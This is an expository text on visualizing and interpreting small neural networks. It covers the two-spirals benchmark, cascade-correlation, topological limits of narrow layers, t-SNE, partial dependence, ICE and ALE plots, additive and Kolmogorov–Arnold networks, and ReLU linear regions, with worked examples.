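*Learning to Tell Two Spirals Apart* (Lang and Witbrock, 1988) used a network with three hidden layers of five units each. Every unit receives the two inputs and the activities of all units in all earlier layers. Connections that skip a layer are called shortcuts. Counting its bias, each unit has 3 adjustable numbers in the first layer, 8 in the second and 13 in the third, and the output unit has 18. The total is 15 + 40 + 65 + 18 = 138.

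They trained the network three times with each of three methods. An epoch is one sweep through all 194 points.

| Training method | Epochs in each run | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation, squared error | 18,900; 22,300; 19,000 | about 20,000 |
| Backpropagation, cross-entropy error | 16,200; 8,600; 7,600 | about 11,000 |
| Quickprop | 4,500; 12,300; 6,800 | about 7,900 |

All nine runs succeeded. Cross-entropy is an error measure that keeps the output unit's error signal strong when the output is confidently wrong. With squared error, that signal almost disappears because the logistic curve is flat at its ends. Quickprop uses the change in the error's slope since the last step to estimate how far to move each weight. Its runs also used a different error measure from the other two sets of runs, so their speed may not be due to quickprop alone.

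Lang and Witbrock had failed with networks that connected only neighbouring layers. They attribute this to the error signal weakening at every layer on its way back. The starting weights lay between −0.1 and 0.1, and a logistic unit's slope is at most 0.25, so at the start of training a third-layer unit receives at most 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025 of the output's error signal. Without shortcuts, each earlier layer can receive at most 0.25 × 5 × 0.1 = 0.125 of the signal in the layer after it, so at most 0.0004 of the output's signal reaches the first layer. A shortcut from the first layer to the output carries up to 0.025 directly.

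The vertical line suggests a second reason. Suppose the units were step functions and the network had no shortcuts. The line crosses each first-layer unit's boundary at most once, so the five units divide it into at most six stretches. Within a stretch, the first-layer activities are constant, and so is the output, because every later unit depends only on those activities. The output could therefore switch at most five times, but the task requires 13 switches. Shortcuts remove this limit because they give later units the coordinates, so those units can switch within a stretch. Logistic units are less restricted than steps because their activities change gradually, but five nearly sharp edges would still give the later layers little information about position along the line.

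Shortcuts are unnecessary if the first layer is wide enough. *Two Spirals* reports that Dennis Walker of SAIC trained a network with no shortcuts, hidden layers of 20 and 10 units, and 281 weights and biases in 13,900 epochs. With 16 and 8 units, training took 300,000 epochs. Russell Leighton of MITRE used layers of the same sizes as Lang and Witbrock's and averaged about 4,000 epochs over three runs, but a few of his other runs got stuck with one or two points misclassified.

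### From straight edges to spirals

The usual response plot for this task is a square map of the input plane, shaded light where a unit is active and dark where it is not. In the first layer, each map shows a single straight edge. The five maps differ only in the edge's angle, position and sharpness.

In the second layer the edges bend. For example, let h = σ(10x) be a first-layer unit with a vertical edge at x = 0, and let a second-layer unit compute σ(5y + 10h − 5), where the 5y term comes through a shortcut connection. The second unit's output is halfway between 0 and 1 along its edge, y = 1 − 2h. On the left h is close to 0, so the edge runs along y = 1. On the right h is close to 1, so it runs along y = −1, and a steep S-shaped curve joins the two lines near x = 0. With five first-layer units as inputs, an edge can bend several times, and two edges can enclose a band, as in the ridge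 of the XOR network's output.

The third layer's maps contain longer bent bands, some of which follow part of a spiral arm. The output unit adds and subtracts all of these maps, and its map shows the two spirals.

This sequence shows how a network built from straight edges can produce a spiral, and readers can check each step by adding up the earlier maps with the printed weights. The sequence doesn't explain why the network has these particular edges and bands. The edges come from the random starting weights and thousands of small corrections. A person might solve the task with a short formula, because all 194 points obey the rule "answer 1 if sin(πr + θ) is positive", where r is the distance from the centre and θ is the angle clockwise from the vertical, but none of the network's maps needs to resemble r or θ.

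The formula and the network also differ outside the region covered by the training points. The formula's spirals continue forever, but the network's output eventually stops alternating along almost any straight path away from the centre, because its units settle at the ends of their ranges.

### A network that grows one unit at a time

Fahlman and Lebiere (1990), in *The Cascade-Correlation Learning Architecture*, blamed the slowness of backpropagation partly on the fact that all the weights change at once. Each hidden unit has to adapt to other units that are still changing too. Their method, cascade-correlation, trains one hidden unit at a time:

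1. Start with no hidden units and train the connections from the inputs to the output until the error stops falling.
2. Train a new unit, not yet connected to the output, so that its activity rises and falls with the remaining error.
3. Freeze the new unit's incoming weights, connect it to the output, and retrain all the output weights.
4. Repeat from step 2 until the error is small enough.

For a single output, step 2 maximizes

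S = |Σ (V − V̄)(E − Ē)|

where V is the new unit's activity for a training point, E is the error there, V̄ and Ē are their averages, and the sum runs over all points. The sign doesn't matter, because an output weight of the opposite sign can turn a unit that matches the error into one that cancels it. On the spirals, Fahlman and Lebiere trained eight candidates from different random weights each time and kept the best. Every new unit receives the inputs and the activities of all earlier hidden units, so it forms a layer of its own, with shortcuts to everything before it.

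All 100 of Fahlman and Lebiere's cascade-correlation runs succeeded, in 1,700 epochs on average. The finished networks had between 12 and 19 hidden units, with a median of 15, the same as in Lang and Witbrock's network. A cascade-correlation epoch needs less arithmetic than an epoch of quickprop or backpropagation, so Fahlman and Lebiere also counted how often a signal or error crosses a connection. The average was about 19 million crossings, against 438 million for quickprop and 1.1 billion for ordinary backpropagation.

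A network with 12 hidden units classified every training point correctly. In a plot of its output, the bands follow the spirals smoothly for about the first one and a half turns from the centre but become lumpy farther out, where the points are sparser. Neighbours on the same spiral are about 0.12 apart at the inner end and 1.27 apart at the outer end, while the gap between the two spirals stays at 1. Beyond a radius of about 5.1, every point's nearest neighbour belongs to the other spiral, and the training points do little to constrain the output between them. Lang and Witbrock's network produced a similar map with somewhat more lumps.

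Cascade-correlation partly explains why a network has the units it has. Each unit was added because, of eight candidates, it best matched the remaining errors. Its map never changes afterwards, so the maps in order form a history of the run. But those errors depended on the earlier units, which also came from random candidates, and the solutions ranged from 12 to 19 units. A unit's role can also change later, because its output weight keeps changing after its map is fixed.

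### Layers as movements of points

We can follow the points instead of shading the input plane. In the earlier hidden-space plot of the XOR network, one layer brought two corners of a square together. *Neural Networks, Manifolds, and Topology* (2014), a blog post by Olah, treats every layer as a movement of this kind. A tanh layer with two inputs and two units computes tanh(Wx + b), which moves the plane in three stages. Multiplying by W rotates, stretches, shears or mirrors it, adding b slides it, and tanh squeezes it into a square. An animation can show each stage gradually.

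In one of Olah's animations, four hidden layers pull apart two slightly entangled spirals until a straight line separates them. In another, a network fails on spirals that are more entangled. Olah stresses that the task is hard because the layers are narrow, and that wider ones would make it easy.

Some shapes are impossible for narrow layers, not merely difficult. Suppose one class fills a disc of radius 1/3 and the other fills the ring around it between radii 2/3 and 1. Olah argues that no network can separate them unless some layer has at least three units, no matter how many layers it has. The argument considers what a layer of two units can do to the plane:

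- If W is invertible, meaning that it doesn't flatten the plane onto a line or a point, the layer is a homeomorphism. It moves points continuously, never puts two points in the same place, and has a continuous inverse. The ring still surrounds the disc afterwards, however distorted both are. No straight line can have the whole ring on one side and the disc on the other, because everything inside a closed curve lies on the same side of a line as the curve itself.
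- If W is not invertible, the layer flattens the plane along some direction. Any line through the disc in that direction also passes through the ring, so a point of the disc lands on a point of the ring. No later layer can tell them apart.

The first case also requires an activation function that is continuous and has a continuous inverse. Tanh, the logistic function and softplus (a smooth version of ReLU) qualify, but ReLU doesn't, because it sends all negative numbers to zero. The conclusion still holds for ReLU. If a ReLU network with two units per layer could separate the centre of the disc from a circle inside the ring, replacing the flat side of ReLU with a very slight slope would hardly change the network's outputs, so the new network would separate them too. The argument above shows that this is impossible, because the sloped version of ReLU has a continuous inverse.

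A third unit solves the problem. The edges of three steep units can form an equilateral triangle around the disc, with each edge 1/3 from the centre. The triangle's corners are then exactly 2/3 from the centre, so it just fits inside the ring. All three units are on for every point of the disc, and at least one is off for every point of the ring. In the three-dimensional hidden space, the disc therefore maps to the corner (1, 1, 1), which a plane can cut off from the ring.

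The argument applies to complete shapes, but a network trains on a finite number of points. A ring of separate dots has gaps, and a network can stretch the plane until the disc passes through one of them. Olah expects networks to do this when they can't separate the complete shapes, and his two-unit network reached 80% accuracy. That figure is hard to judge without the proportions of the two classes, because answering "ring" every time would score 83% if the points were spread evenly over both areas.

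Lang and Witbrock's shortcuts also make the argument inapplicable to their network, because later layers receive the original coordinates along with the hidden activities. The input to the second layer has 7 dimensions, the input to the third has 12, and the input to the output unit has 17. Neither spiral encloses the other, so even narrow layers could in principle untangle them.

In a discussion of the essay *Deep Learning Is Applied Topology* (2025), Olah wrote that he had made little progress using topology after a decade of trying. He had found it more useful to look for concepts that correspond to directions in a layer's hidden space, and for the circuits that connect them. His assessment seems fair for large networks. But for a network with two units per layer, the disc and the ring remain a rare case in which a drawing leads to a proof that training must fail.

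### Watching it happen

Several programs have let people watch such networks learn. In *Case studies in the use of a hyperplane animator*, Pratt and Nicodemus (1994) drew the boundaries of units in two-input networks as lines that moved during training. With more inputs, these lines become hyperplanes. Pratt and Nicodemus used the animations to form hypotheses about learning that they could test on networks with more inputs. The results included new algorithms for removing unnecessary units, reusing what one network had learned in another, and training with only positive examples.

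TensorFlow Playground, a later program from Google, runs in a web browser and shows a small shaded response plot for every unit. Users can add units or layers and choose a dataset, such as a disc in a ring or a pair of spirals. In one exercise, Google points out that a single hidden layer of two units can produce only shapes made from the units' two lines. Three units are enough for the exercise's data, but many runs effectively lose one of them during training and fail. The plots show when a unit has been lost, which a falling error curve cannot show.

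### Flattening a wide layer

*Visualizing the Hidden Activity of Artificial Neural Networks* uses t-SNE to plot the hidden space of a layer of a thousand units, with each input shown as a point on the page. t-SNE scores how close each pair of inputs is in the hidden space and on the page, and moves the points to make the two sets of scores agree as closely as possible. It is designed mainly to keep close neighbours together, so the distances between far-apart groups mean little, and the axes have no meaning.

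One of the paper's networks had four hidden layers of 1,000 ReLU units and learned to recognise handwritten digits. To measure how well the digits separated in the plot, Rauber and his co-authors took each point's six nearest neighbours and counted how many showed the same digit. For the last hidden layer, the share was 84% before training, when the weights were random, and 98% after. For the raw pixels, it was 89%. Most of the grouping was therefore already in the images, and a plot of the trained network alone would have overstated the effect of training.

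A projection can also create groups that don't exist in the hidden space. In a thousand dimensions, 1,001 points can all be equally far from one another, but on a page at most three can, so a plot of those 1,001 points has to put some closer together than others. The paper warns that the outliers it discusses may appear with some random starts of t-SNE but not with others, and it recommends measuring how well a projection preserves neighbourhoods before relying on it.

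A t-SNE plot can also hide a separation that exists. In a plot of another network's last hidden layer, the points for photographs of ten kinds of object overlapped heavily, and only 53% of nearest neighbours belonged to the same class. Yet the network classified 79% of the photographs correctly, and its output layer used only weighted sums of those same hidden activities. Clear separation in the plot is better evidence than overlap, because t-SNE doesn't use the class labels and is unlikely to separate the classes by chance.

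The paper's most convincing use of a projection includes a test outside the plot. In the projection of house-number photographs, each digit formed two clusters, one of dark digits on a light background and one of light digits on a dark background. Rauber and his co-authors guessed that this difference made the task harder. They converted every photograph to a picture of its edges, which look alike in both cases, and retrained the networks. The double clusters disappeared. Accuracy rose by 4.0 percentage points in the network with four layers of 1,000 units, and by 0.65 points in a more accurate network whose early units each read only a small patch of the image.

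## A lung-cancer risk network and plots for many inputs

A shaded map shows everything the two-spirals network computes, because the network has only two inputs. A network that estimates the risk of lung cancer from a person's smoking and drinking can have 19 inputs. We could plot its output against two inputs at a time, but there are 171 pairs, and every map would depend on the values we chose for the other 17 inputs.

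*Visualizing the Function Computed by a Feedforward Neural Network* presents a method that lets the other inputs vary and demonstrates it on a lung-cancer network. According to Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013) in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, the method samples points from the input space and plots the network's predictions in one scatterplot per input.

Two formulas illustrate what to look for in such a scatterplot. Suppose x₁ and x₂ both range from −1 to 1. For x₁² + x₂, the points plotted against x₁ fill a band that follows a parabola and is 2 units high everywhere. The bend shows that the function is nonlinear in x₁. For x₁x₂, the points form a bow tie, because every prediction is 0 at x₁ = 0 but predictions range from −1 to 1 at x₁ = 1. The changing height is a sign of an interaction, where the effect of one input depends on the value of another.

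### Smoking, drinking and cancer

Plate, Bert and colleagues describe networks for this problem in more detail in *A comparison between neural networks and other statistical techniques*. Their data came from 15,463 cancer patients in British Columbia who had answered a questionnaire about their lives. After dropping incomplete records, the researchers had 6,367 people for training and 3,195 for testing. The networks' inputs were the person's age and, for each of six habits (cigarettes, cigars, pipes, beer, wine and spirits), the years of use, the amount per day or week, and the years since quitting.

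Each network had one hidden layer of tanh units and predicted one type of cancer. The squamous-cell lung cancer data included 694 cases and 3,694 controls, who had other cancers that researchers did not suspect tobacco of causing. Cases made up about 16% of the data only because of how the researchers chose the controls, so the height of a risk curve means little by itself, and its shape is more informative.

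The best predictions came from a committee that averaged the outputs of 18 networks, each with one to four hidden units. A committee has no single set of weights to draw, but input–output plots still work.

The usual tool for such data is logistic regression, which is a single logistic unit. Its pre-activation is the logarithm of the odds, to which each input adds a separate term. People report such a model with statements like Plate and colleagues' example, that smoking 20 to 29 cigarettes a day multiplies a man's odds of lung cancer by 11.5. That factor would raise a risk of 1% to about 10%, and a risk of 20% to about 74%. On a plot of probabilities, smoking would therefore seem to interact with the inputs that made the starting risk higher, although the model contains no interaction. Plotting the log-odds avoids this because smoking adds the same amount whatever the starting risk.

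The committee was only slightly better than logistic regression. Across 28 types of cancer, it reduced the error on the test cases by 8.3% compared with predicting the average rate for everyone. A logistic regression that used only age and years of cigarette smoking reduced it by 7.1%. The researchers had found earlier that logistic models improved when given the square of age and yes-or-no inputs for whether a person had ever had each habit. The nonlinear effects they could identify were therefore simple ones, a bend in the effect of age and a jump in risk between people who had never had a habit and those who had.

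To check that the networks could find more complicated relationships, Plate and colleagues made up data for six fictitious cancers, using formulas to assign them to the same people. Two of the formulas included an interaction between years of beer drinking and years of cigar smoking. The networks predicted these cancers about as well as models given the correct form in advance, which makes it more likely that the real data contain few strong interactions.

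Networks with two hidden units and no effective protection against fitting noise did worse on the real test cases than predicting the average rate for every case. Plots of such a network could accurately show its many bends and interactions, even though none of them reflected actual cancer risk.

### Averages that hide an effect

Jerome Friedman's partial dependence plot of 2001 reduces the scatterplot to one curve per input. To find the height of the curve for x₁ at some value a, we set x₁ to a in every training case, leave the other inputs alone, and average the network's outputs:

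PD₁(a) = (1/N) Σ f(a, x₂ᵢ, …, xₙᵢ)

The sum runs over the N cases, and x₂ᵢ is the value of x₂ in case i.

Averaging can remove the effect completely. Take f = x₁x₂, with both inputs spread evenly and independently between −1 and 1. Then PD₁(a) is a times the average of x₂, which is 0, so the curve is flat. The curve for x₂ is flat for the same reason. Someone who saw only these two plots would conclude that neither input matters, even though together they determine the output. If x₂ were instead spread between 0 and 1, its average would be ½, and the curve for x₁ would be a line with slope ½. The plot therefore depends on the data as well as the network.

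The remedy that Goldstein and colleagues propose is to draw a separate curve for each case before averaging. They call these individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves. The table gives four of them for f = x₁x₂:

| Value of x₂ in the case | Output at x₁ = −1 | Output at x₁ = 0 | Output at x₁ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | −0.8 |
| −0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | −0.3 |
| 0.4 | −0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 0.7 | −0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |
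| Average | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each row is a straight line through the origin with slope x₂. The bottom row is the partial dependence curve.

The curves also show differences between functions that a scatterplot can't. The scatterplot of |x₁|x₂ against x₁ is the same bow tie as for x₁x₂, because x₂ is as often negative as positive. But the individual curves of |x₁|x₂ are V-shaped, while those of x₁x₂ are straight.

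If an input does not interact with the others, its curves all have the same shape and differ only in height. Goldstein and colleagues make this easier to check by shifting the curves to start from the same point, or by plotting their slopes. They also colour the curves by the value of another input to see whether that input is responsible for an interaction.

Goldstein and colleagues tried this on a network with three hidden units, which predicted tasters' scores for about 5,000 Portuguese white wines from 11 chemical measurements. The partial dependence curve for pH rose in a nearly straight line. The individual curves rose for high-alcohol wines, but for many low-alcohol wines they fell and then rose. No low-alcohol wines had a pH in the range where the curves rose again, so that part is an extrapolation. The plot makes the extrapolation visible by marking each wine's actual pH on its curve.

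Goldstein and colleagues then tested whether the interaction was in the wines or only in the network. They generated 19 artificial datasets in which pH did not interact with anything, trained a network on each, and mixed the resulting plots with the real one. If there were no real interaction, a viewer would have a 1 in 20 chance of picking out the real plot. The real plot was among the most extreme, but they admit that it could easily be confused with one of the others, and they call the evidence modest. They also warn that such networks are very sensitive to the number of hidden units and the amount of weight decay.

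### Inputs that move together

Partial dependence is also unreliable when inputs are correlated. To find the plot's value at 40 years of smoking, for example, we set every person's years of smoking to 40, even for 30-year-olds, and average the network's outputs. That average includes outputs for people who cannot exist.

A small example shows how much this can matter. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are equal in every training case and spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the network computes

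f = x₁ + 5(x₁ − x₂)²

The second term is zero for every case, so the output on the data is x₁. But the partial dependence curve for x₁ is a + 5(a² + ⅓), which falls from 5.67 at a = −1 to about 1.62 near a = −0.1, then climbs to 7.67 at a = 1. The U shape comes entirely from input combinations that never occur.

Accumulated local effects (ALE) plots avoid most of these combinations by moving each case only a short distance:

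1. Divide the range of x₁ into short intervals.
2. For each case in an interval, compute how much the output changes when x₁ moves from the lower end of the interval to the upper end, with the other inputs left alone.
3. Average the changes within each interval.
4. Add up the averages from left to right, and shift the whole curve so that its average height is zero.

In the example, the intervals are 0.1 wide, and the output changes by an average of 0.1 across each interval. The squared term raises the output for some cases and lowers it for others by the same amount, so the curve is a straight line with slope 1, as it should be.

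A simpler way to avoid impossible cases is to average the network's outputs over the cases whose x₁ is close to a. But if the network used only x₂, this average would still rise with x₁, because the two inputs rise together. ALE would correctly give a flat curve for x₁, since changing x₁ alone would not change the network's output.

ALE does not solve the problem of interactions. For f = x₁x₂ with independent inputs, the average change in every interval is again zero. If the two inputs are always equal, the slope at x₁ is x₂, which now equals x₁. Adding up the slopes gives x₁²/2 − 1/6, and the curve for x₂ is the same. Adding both curves to the average output of ⅓ gives x₁², which is what the network computes on those cases, whereas partial dependence would still show two flat lines.

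Both methods can also plot a surface for two inputs at a time, which would reveal the product x₁x₂. But x₁x₂x₃ would give flat partial dependence surfaces for all three pairs if the inputs were independent and averaged zero. A product of n such inputs adds nothing to any plot that averages over one or more of them. When each input is either −1 or 1, the product is parity, which was also hard for Minsky and Papert's perceptrons.

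To check how a network behaves near its training cases, Duch adds small random amounts to all the measurements of each wine at once and plots the three outputs again in his triangle. One network with 30 hidden units had made no errors on the training wines, but its three outputs were all low for some of the slightly altered wines. The plot shows that the network is unreliable near those wines, but it doesn't show which measurement is responsible.

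### Comparing hidden units with known quantities

All of these plots show the effects of inputs that someone chose in advance, but the quantity that matters may be a combination of many inputs. Roxlo and Reece (2018), in *Opening the black box of neural nets*, looked for such combinations inside a network that sorts simulated particle collisions. It had to distinguish collisions that produced stops, hypothetical partners of the top quark, from a background of mostly ordinary top quarks.

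The network received 19 numbers, including the momenta and directions of the detected particles and the momentum that seemed to be missing. Its eleven hidden layers narrowed from 128 units to two. Physicists had studied this problem for years and designed variables for it, so Roxlo and Reece could test whether any hidden unit had learned one of those variables.

They measured the mutual information between each unit and each variable, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. They scaled it so that unrelated quantities score 0 and quantities that determine each other score 1. Unlike ordinary correlation, it detects curved relationships. For heavy stops, some individual units scored high with a variable that physicists had designed for this purpose. The network performed at least about as well as that variable, apparently with a simpler pattern. It selected collisions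 in which a lot of momentum was missing in the direction opposite both detected leptons (electrons or muons).

A high score doesn't show how a unit computes the variable, or that later layers use it. Roxlo and Reece therefore also measured which inputs and earlier units affect a given unit. They replaced one input with a value from another collision and recorded the average size of the change in the unit's activity, divided by the activity's spread. For f = x₁x₂ with independent inputs between −1 and 1, this measure is 1 for each input, since the average size of the change and the spread are both ⅓. Because the measure ignores the signs of the changes, it detects the effect that partial dependence misses but doesn't give the effect's direction. Like partial dependence, it treats the inputs as independent.

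For stops with almost the same mass as the top quark, the network had learned some angular relationships that physicists already knew and some more complicated ones that they did not. Comparison with known variables could identify only the first kind. To identify the others, Roxlo and Reece used the network to generate artificial collisions that strongly activated it, then looked for patterns in those collisions.

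### Giving every input its own curve

Another approach is to change the network so that its plots leave nothing out. A neural additive model (2021) has a separate small network for each input and adds up their outputs:

y = g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + … + gₙ(xₙ) + c

If the output is a probability, the model applies a logistic function to the sum. Each g is a function of one number, like the earlier curves built from bends, so its plot fits on a page however many units g contains.

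The *Supplementary Material for Neural Additive Models* plots such a model for the risk of death in intensive care. The plot has one panel for each input, including age, heart rate, bilirubin and sodium, all with the same vertical scale. To find the model's prediction for a patient, a reader looks up the height of each curve at the patient's value and adds the heights and the constant. Nothing can cancel out because this doesn't average over other patients.

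However, the additive model can't represent interactions between inputs. For f = x₁x₂ with independent inputs between −1 and 1, the additive model with the smallest average squared error has two flat curves, so it always predicts 0. Applying a logistic function to the sum still doesn't let the model represent XOR. Each XOR input is either 0 or 1, so only two points on its curve matter, and a straight line through those points can replace the curve. The four inequalities that ruled out a single unit therefore also rule out an additive model.

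Correlated inputs are also still a problem. If x₁ and x₂ are equal in every training case, the curves 5x₁ and −4x₂ fit the data as well as x₁ and a flat line. Each pair describes its own model perfectly, but a doctor who read the first pair as medical evidence would conclude that raising or lowering x₂ is harmful, depending on the outcome being predicted, even though the data can't separate the effects of the two inputs.

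*Interpretable Architecture Neural Networks for Function Visualization* (2023) keeps interactions by arranging the inputs in a chain. In an example with five inputs, the first plot shows the output against x₁ and a number h₁, which the network computes from the other four inputs. The second plot shows h₁ against x₅ and a second number h₂, and so on, until four surfaces show the whole function.

A reader can find where the output is largest by working through the plots in order. One of the highest points in the first plot is at x₁ = 0 and h₁ = 1.5. The second plot shows that h₁ = 1.5 when x₅ = 0 and h₂ = 2, and the third shows that h₂ = 2 when x₄ = 0 and h₃ = −0.5. The last plot shows which values of x₂ and x₃ give h₃ = −0.5.

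Not every function fits into such a chain. For example, x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ equals x₃x₄ when x₁ is 0 and x₂ + x₃x₄ when x₁ is 1. If x₁ is in the first plot, a single smoothly varying number h₁ can't represent both quantities, and putting another input first has the same problem.

### A curve on every connection

Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, which Liu and colleagues introduced in *KAN* (2024), replace the weight on each connection with an adjustable curve. Each unit only adds up its inputs. Without hidden units, the network is an additive model, but hidden layers let it represent interactions.

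The name comes from a theorem by Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold. Any continuous function of n inputs, each within a fixed range, can be written as

f(x) = Φ₁(φ₁₁(x₁) + … + φ₁ₙ(xₙ)) + … + Φ₂ₙ₊₁(φ₂ₙ₊₁,₁(x₁) + … + φ₂ₙ₊₁,ₙ(xₙ))

where every φ and Φ is a continuous function of one number. For two inputs, this is a network with five hidden units. The theorem's curves can be far too jagged to read or to learn, so Liu and colleagues use smooth splines and allow more layers.

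One of their worked examples is the product xy. Training starts with two inputs, five hidden units and one output, and includes a penalty that pushes unneeded curves toward zero. Pruning then removes the hidden units whose curves have almost vanished, which leaves two. The remaining six curves are straight lines and parabolas, and together they use the identity 2xy = (x + y)² − (x² + y²). Written without the scale factors of a particular run, the network is

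h₁ = x + y, h₂ = x² + y², output = h₁²/2 − h₂/2

| (x, y) | h₁ | h₂ | h₁²/2 | −h₂/2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.8) | 1.3 | 0.89 | 0.845 | −0.445 | 0.4 |
| (−0.5, 0.8) | 0.3 | 0.89 | 0.045 | −0.445 | −0.4 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 2 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| (−1, 1) | 0 | 2 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

The function with two flat partial dependence curves is now fully visible. Finally, the user can replace each spline with a formula of the same shape, such as a square, and retrain the remaining constants.

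The reading is not unique, though. The product also equals (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4, which also needs two hidden units but gives the second one a different meaning. Matching a curve to a formula can be ambiguous too. Between −1 and 1, sin x and x − x³/6 differ by at most 0.009, so a slightly inaccurate spline could fit either. But at x = 3, sin x is 0.14 and x − x³/6 is −1.5.

*KAN or MLP* (Yu, Yu and Wang, 2024) compared Kolmogorov–Arnold networks with ordinary networks of the same size and amount of computation. The ordinary networks generally did better on images, text, audio and standard machine-learning data, while Kolmogorov–Arnold networks did better at representing formulas. But ordinary networks with splines as their activation functions matched or beat Kolmogorov–Arnold networks on formulas. The advantage in accuracy therefore seems to come mainly from the splines rather than from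 having a curve on every connection.

The curves on the connections make a small network easier to read, but their number grows quickly. A network with the 19 inputs of the lung-cancer networks and only five hidden units would have 100 curves, and each hidden unit's activity would be the sum of 19 of them.

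## An image-drawing network with every boundary shown

A single drawing of a ReLU network with two inputs can be exact. It shows every line along which a unit switches on or off, and the network is linear between these lines. For networks with many inputs, averages and projections lose information because a page has too few dimensions.

*GINN* (Geometric Illustration of Neural Networks; Darlow and Storkey, 2018) presents such drawings for a network that learned to reproduce a black-and-white picture of a bottle with a diamond in the middle. The network's inputs are a pixel's two coordinates, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and its output is the probability that the pixel is white. Its three hidden layers, each with 16 ReLU units, have 592 weights and biases in total, and the output layer adds a few more. Training took 1.28 million updates, each based on 128 randomly chosen pixels.

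GINN shades the picture by the network's current prediction and draws the switching lines on top, in blue for the first hidden layer, red for the second and green for the third. Users can follow a single unit's line throughout training.

### Why the lines bend

A ReLU unit switches on or off where its pre-activation is zero. For a first-layer unit, this boundary is a straight line across the whole picture, shown in blue. A second-layer unit's pre-activation is a weighted sum of first-layer activities plus a bias. Between the blue lines, each of those activities is either zero or a linear function of the coordinates plus a constant, so the second-layer unit's boundary is straight there too. Where it crosses a blue line, a first-layer unit switches, which adds or removes a term in the sum, so the boundary bends.

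Green lines bend at red lines for the same reason. They can also bend at blue lines because second-layer activities change slope there, even though the first layer has no direct connections to the third.

Inside a region where none of the 48 units switches, each unit either always passes on its pre-activation or always outputs zero. The layers therefore combine into one linear function plus a constant. In GINN's network, this applies to the output before it is converted to a probability.

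A network with two first-layer units and one second-layer unit is small enough to write out in full:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁), h₂ = ReLU(x₂)
y = h₃ = ReLU(2 − h₁ − 2h₂)

| Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Where | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | on | x₁ ≤ 0, x₂ ≤ 0 | 2 |
| on | off | on | 0 < x₁ < 2, x₂ ≤ 0 | 2 − x₁ |
| off | on | on | x₁ ≤ 0, 0 < x₂ < 1 | 2 − 2x₂ |
| on | on | on | x₁ > 0, x₂ > 0, x₁ + 2x₂ < 2 | 2 − x₁ − 2x₂ |
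| on | off | off | x₁ ≥ 2, x₂ ≤ 0 | 0 |
| off | on | off | x₁ ≤ 0, x₂ ≥ 1 | 0 |
| on | on | off | x₁ > 0, x₂ > 0, x₁ + 2x₂ ≥ 2 | 0 |

Unit 3's line runs up along x₁ = 2 to (2, 0), where it meets unit 2's line and bends. It then runs diagonally to (0, 1), where it meets unit 1's line, bends again and continues left along x₂ = 1. The output is flat at 2 in the lower left and slopes down to zero from there. The eighth pattern, with all three units off, never occurs, because unit 3's pre-activation is 2 whenever the other two units are off.

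In *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) distinguish activation regions, which have one on/off pattern each, from linear regions. The last three rows have the same formula, so this network has seven activation regions but only five linear regions. They prove that activation regions are always convex, meaning that the straight line between any two points in a region stays inside it, but linear regions need not be. For example, this network outputs 0 at (3, −3) and (−3, 2), but 2 at their midpoint, (0, −0.5). In most networks the two counts are close, because neighbouring activation regions rarely have the same formula.

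A second-layer line can also end at a first-layer line, but only in special cases, such as a bias of exactly zero, because pre-activations vary continuously. Jane Street's example of such an ending is a unit with a bias of −1 in a region where all the first-layer units are off. But the pre-activation there is −1 up to and including the region's edges, so the unit's line never reaches them.

But a unit's line can consist of separate pieces. Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam (2017), in *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, give the example ReLU(4hₐ + 2h_b − 3), where hₐ = ReLU(x₁) and h_b = ReLU(1 − x₁). This unit is on when x₁ is below −0.5, off between −0.5 and 0.5, and on again above 0.5.

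### What the lines did during training

Early in training, the first-layer lines slid across the picture without turning, and their slopes changed later. Darlow and Storkey conclude that the biases changed before the weights did. The drawing doesn't quite prove this, because increasing both of a unit's weights by the same factor also slides its line towards the origin without turning it. By the end, lines from several layers tended to pass through or bend at the corners of the bottle.

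Two third-layer units that had started differently ended with almost the same line. Darlow and Storkey call them copycats and regard the duplication as inefficient. That is plausible, but a line alone doesn't show which side a unit is active on or how steeply its activity rises, so two units with the same line can still do different things.

The boundary of another third-layer unit flipped between two quite different lines late in training, when the updates were tiny, without affecting the error. The paper doesn't explain this, but a nearly flat pre-activation can cause it. For example, a pre-activation of 0.001x₁ − 0.0005 crosses zero at x₁ = 0.5. Changing the constant to −0.0002 moves the line to x₁ = 0.2, although the unit's activity changes by no more than 0.0003. A drawing that gives every line the same thickness can therefore make an irrelevant unit look important.

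One of the four training runs never drew the diamond. Darlow and Storkey suggest that its early layers may have missed the picture's left-right symmetry, which was partly visible in the lines of a more successful run. They also suggest that its starting weights may have confined later units to unhelpful regions. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Darlow (2018) notes that the failed network drew the top of the bottle much better than a successful one did. The lines show where this network used its units but not why, and four runs are too few to tell whether symmetry helps or simply accompanies a good result.

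### Counting the regions

Suppose we draw lines one at a time, with no two parallel and no three meeting at a point. The nth line crosses the n − 1 earlier lines, which cut it into n pieces, and each piece divides one region in two. So n lines make 1 + (1 + 2 + … + n) regions, which equals

1 + n + n(n − 1)/2

Other arrangements make fewer regions. Jane Street's eight units give 37 regions, out of 256 conceivable on/off patterns. GINN's 16 first-layer units give at most 137 regions.

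With more layers, the possible numbers are much larger. For two inputs and 48 hidden units, they are:

| Quantity | Number |
|---|---|
| Conceivable on/off patterns, 2⁴⁸ | about 281 trillion |
| Upper bound for three layers of 16 units | 2,571,353 |
| Regions that suitable weights can produce in three layers of 16 units | at least 561,152 |
| Maximum for one layer of 48 units | 1,177 |
| Typical number with random starting weights | about 1,152 |

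Within each of the first layer's 137 regions, the second layer's lines are straight, so they divide the region into at most 137 parts. The third layer can divide each of those parts in the same way, which gives the upper bound of 137³. Serra and colleagues prove a more general bound that is often lower than this product, but the two are equal here.

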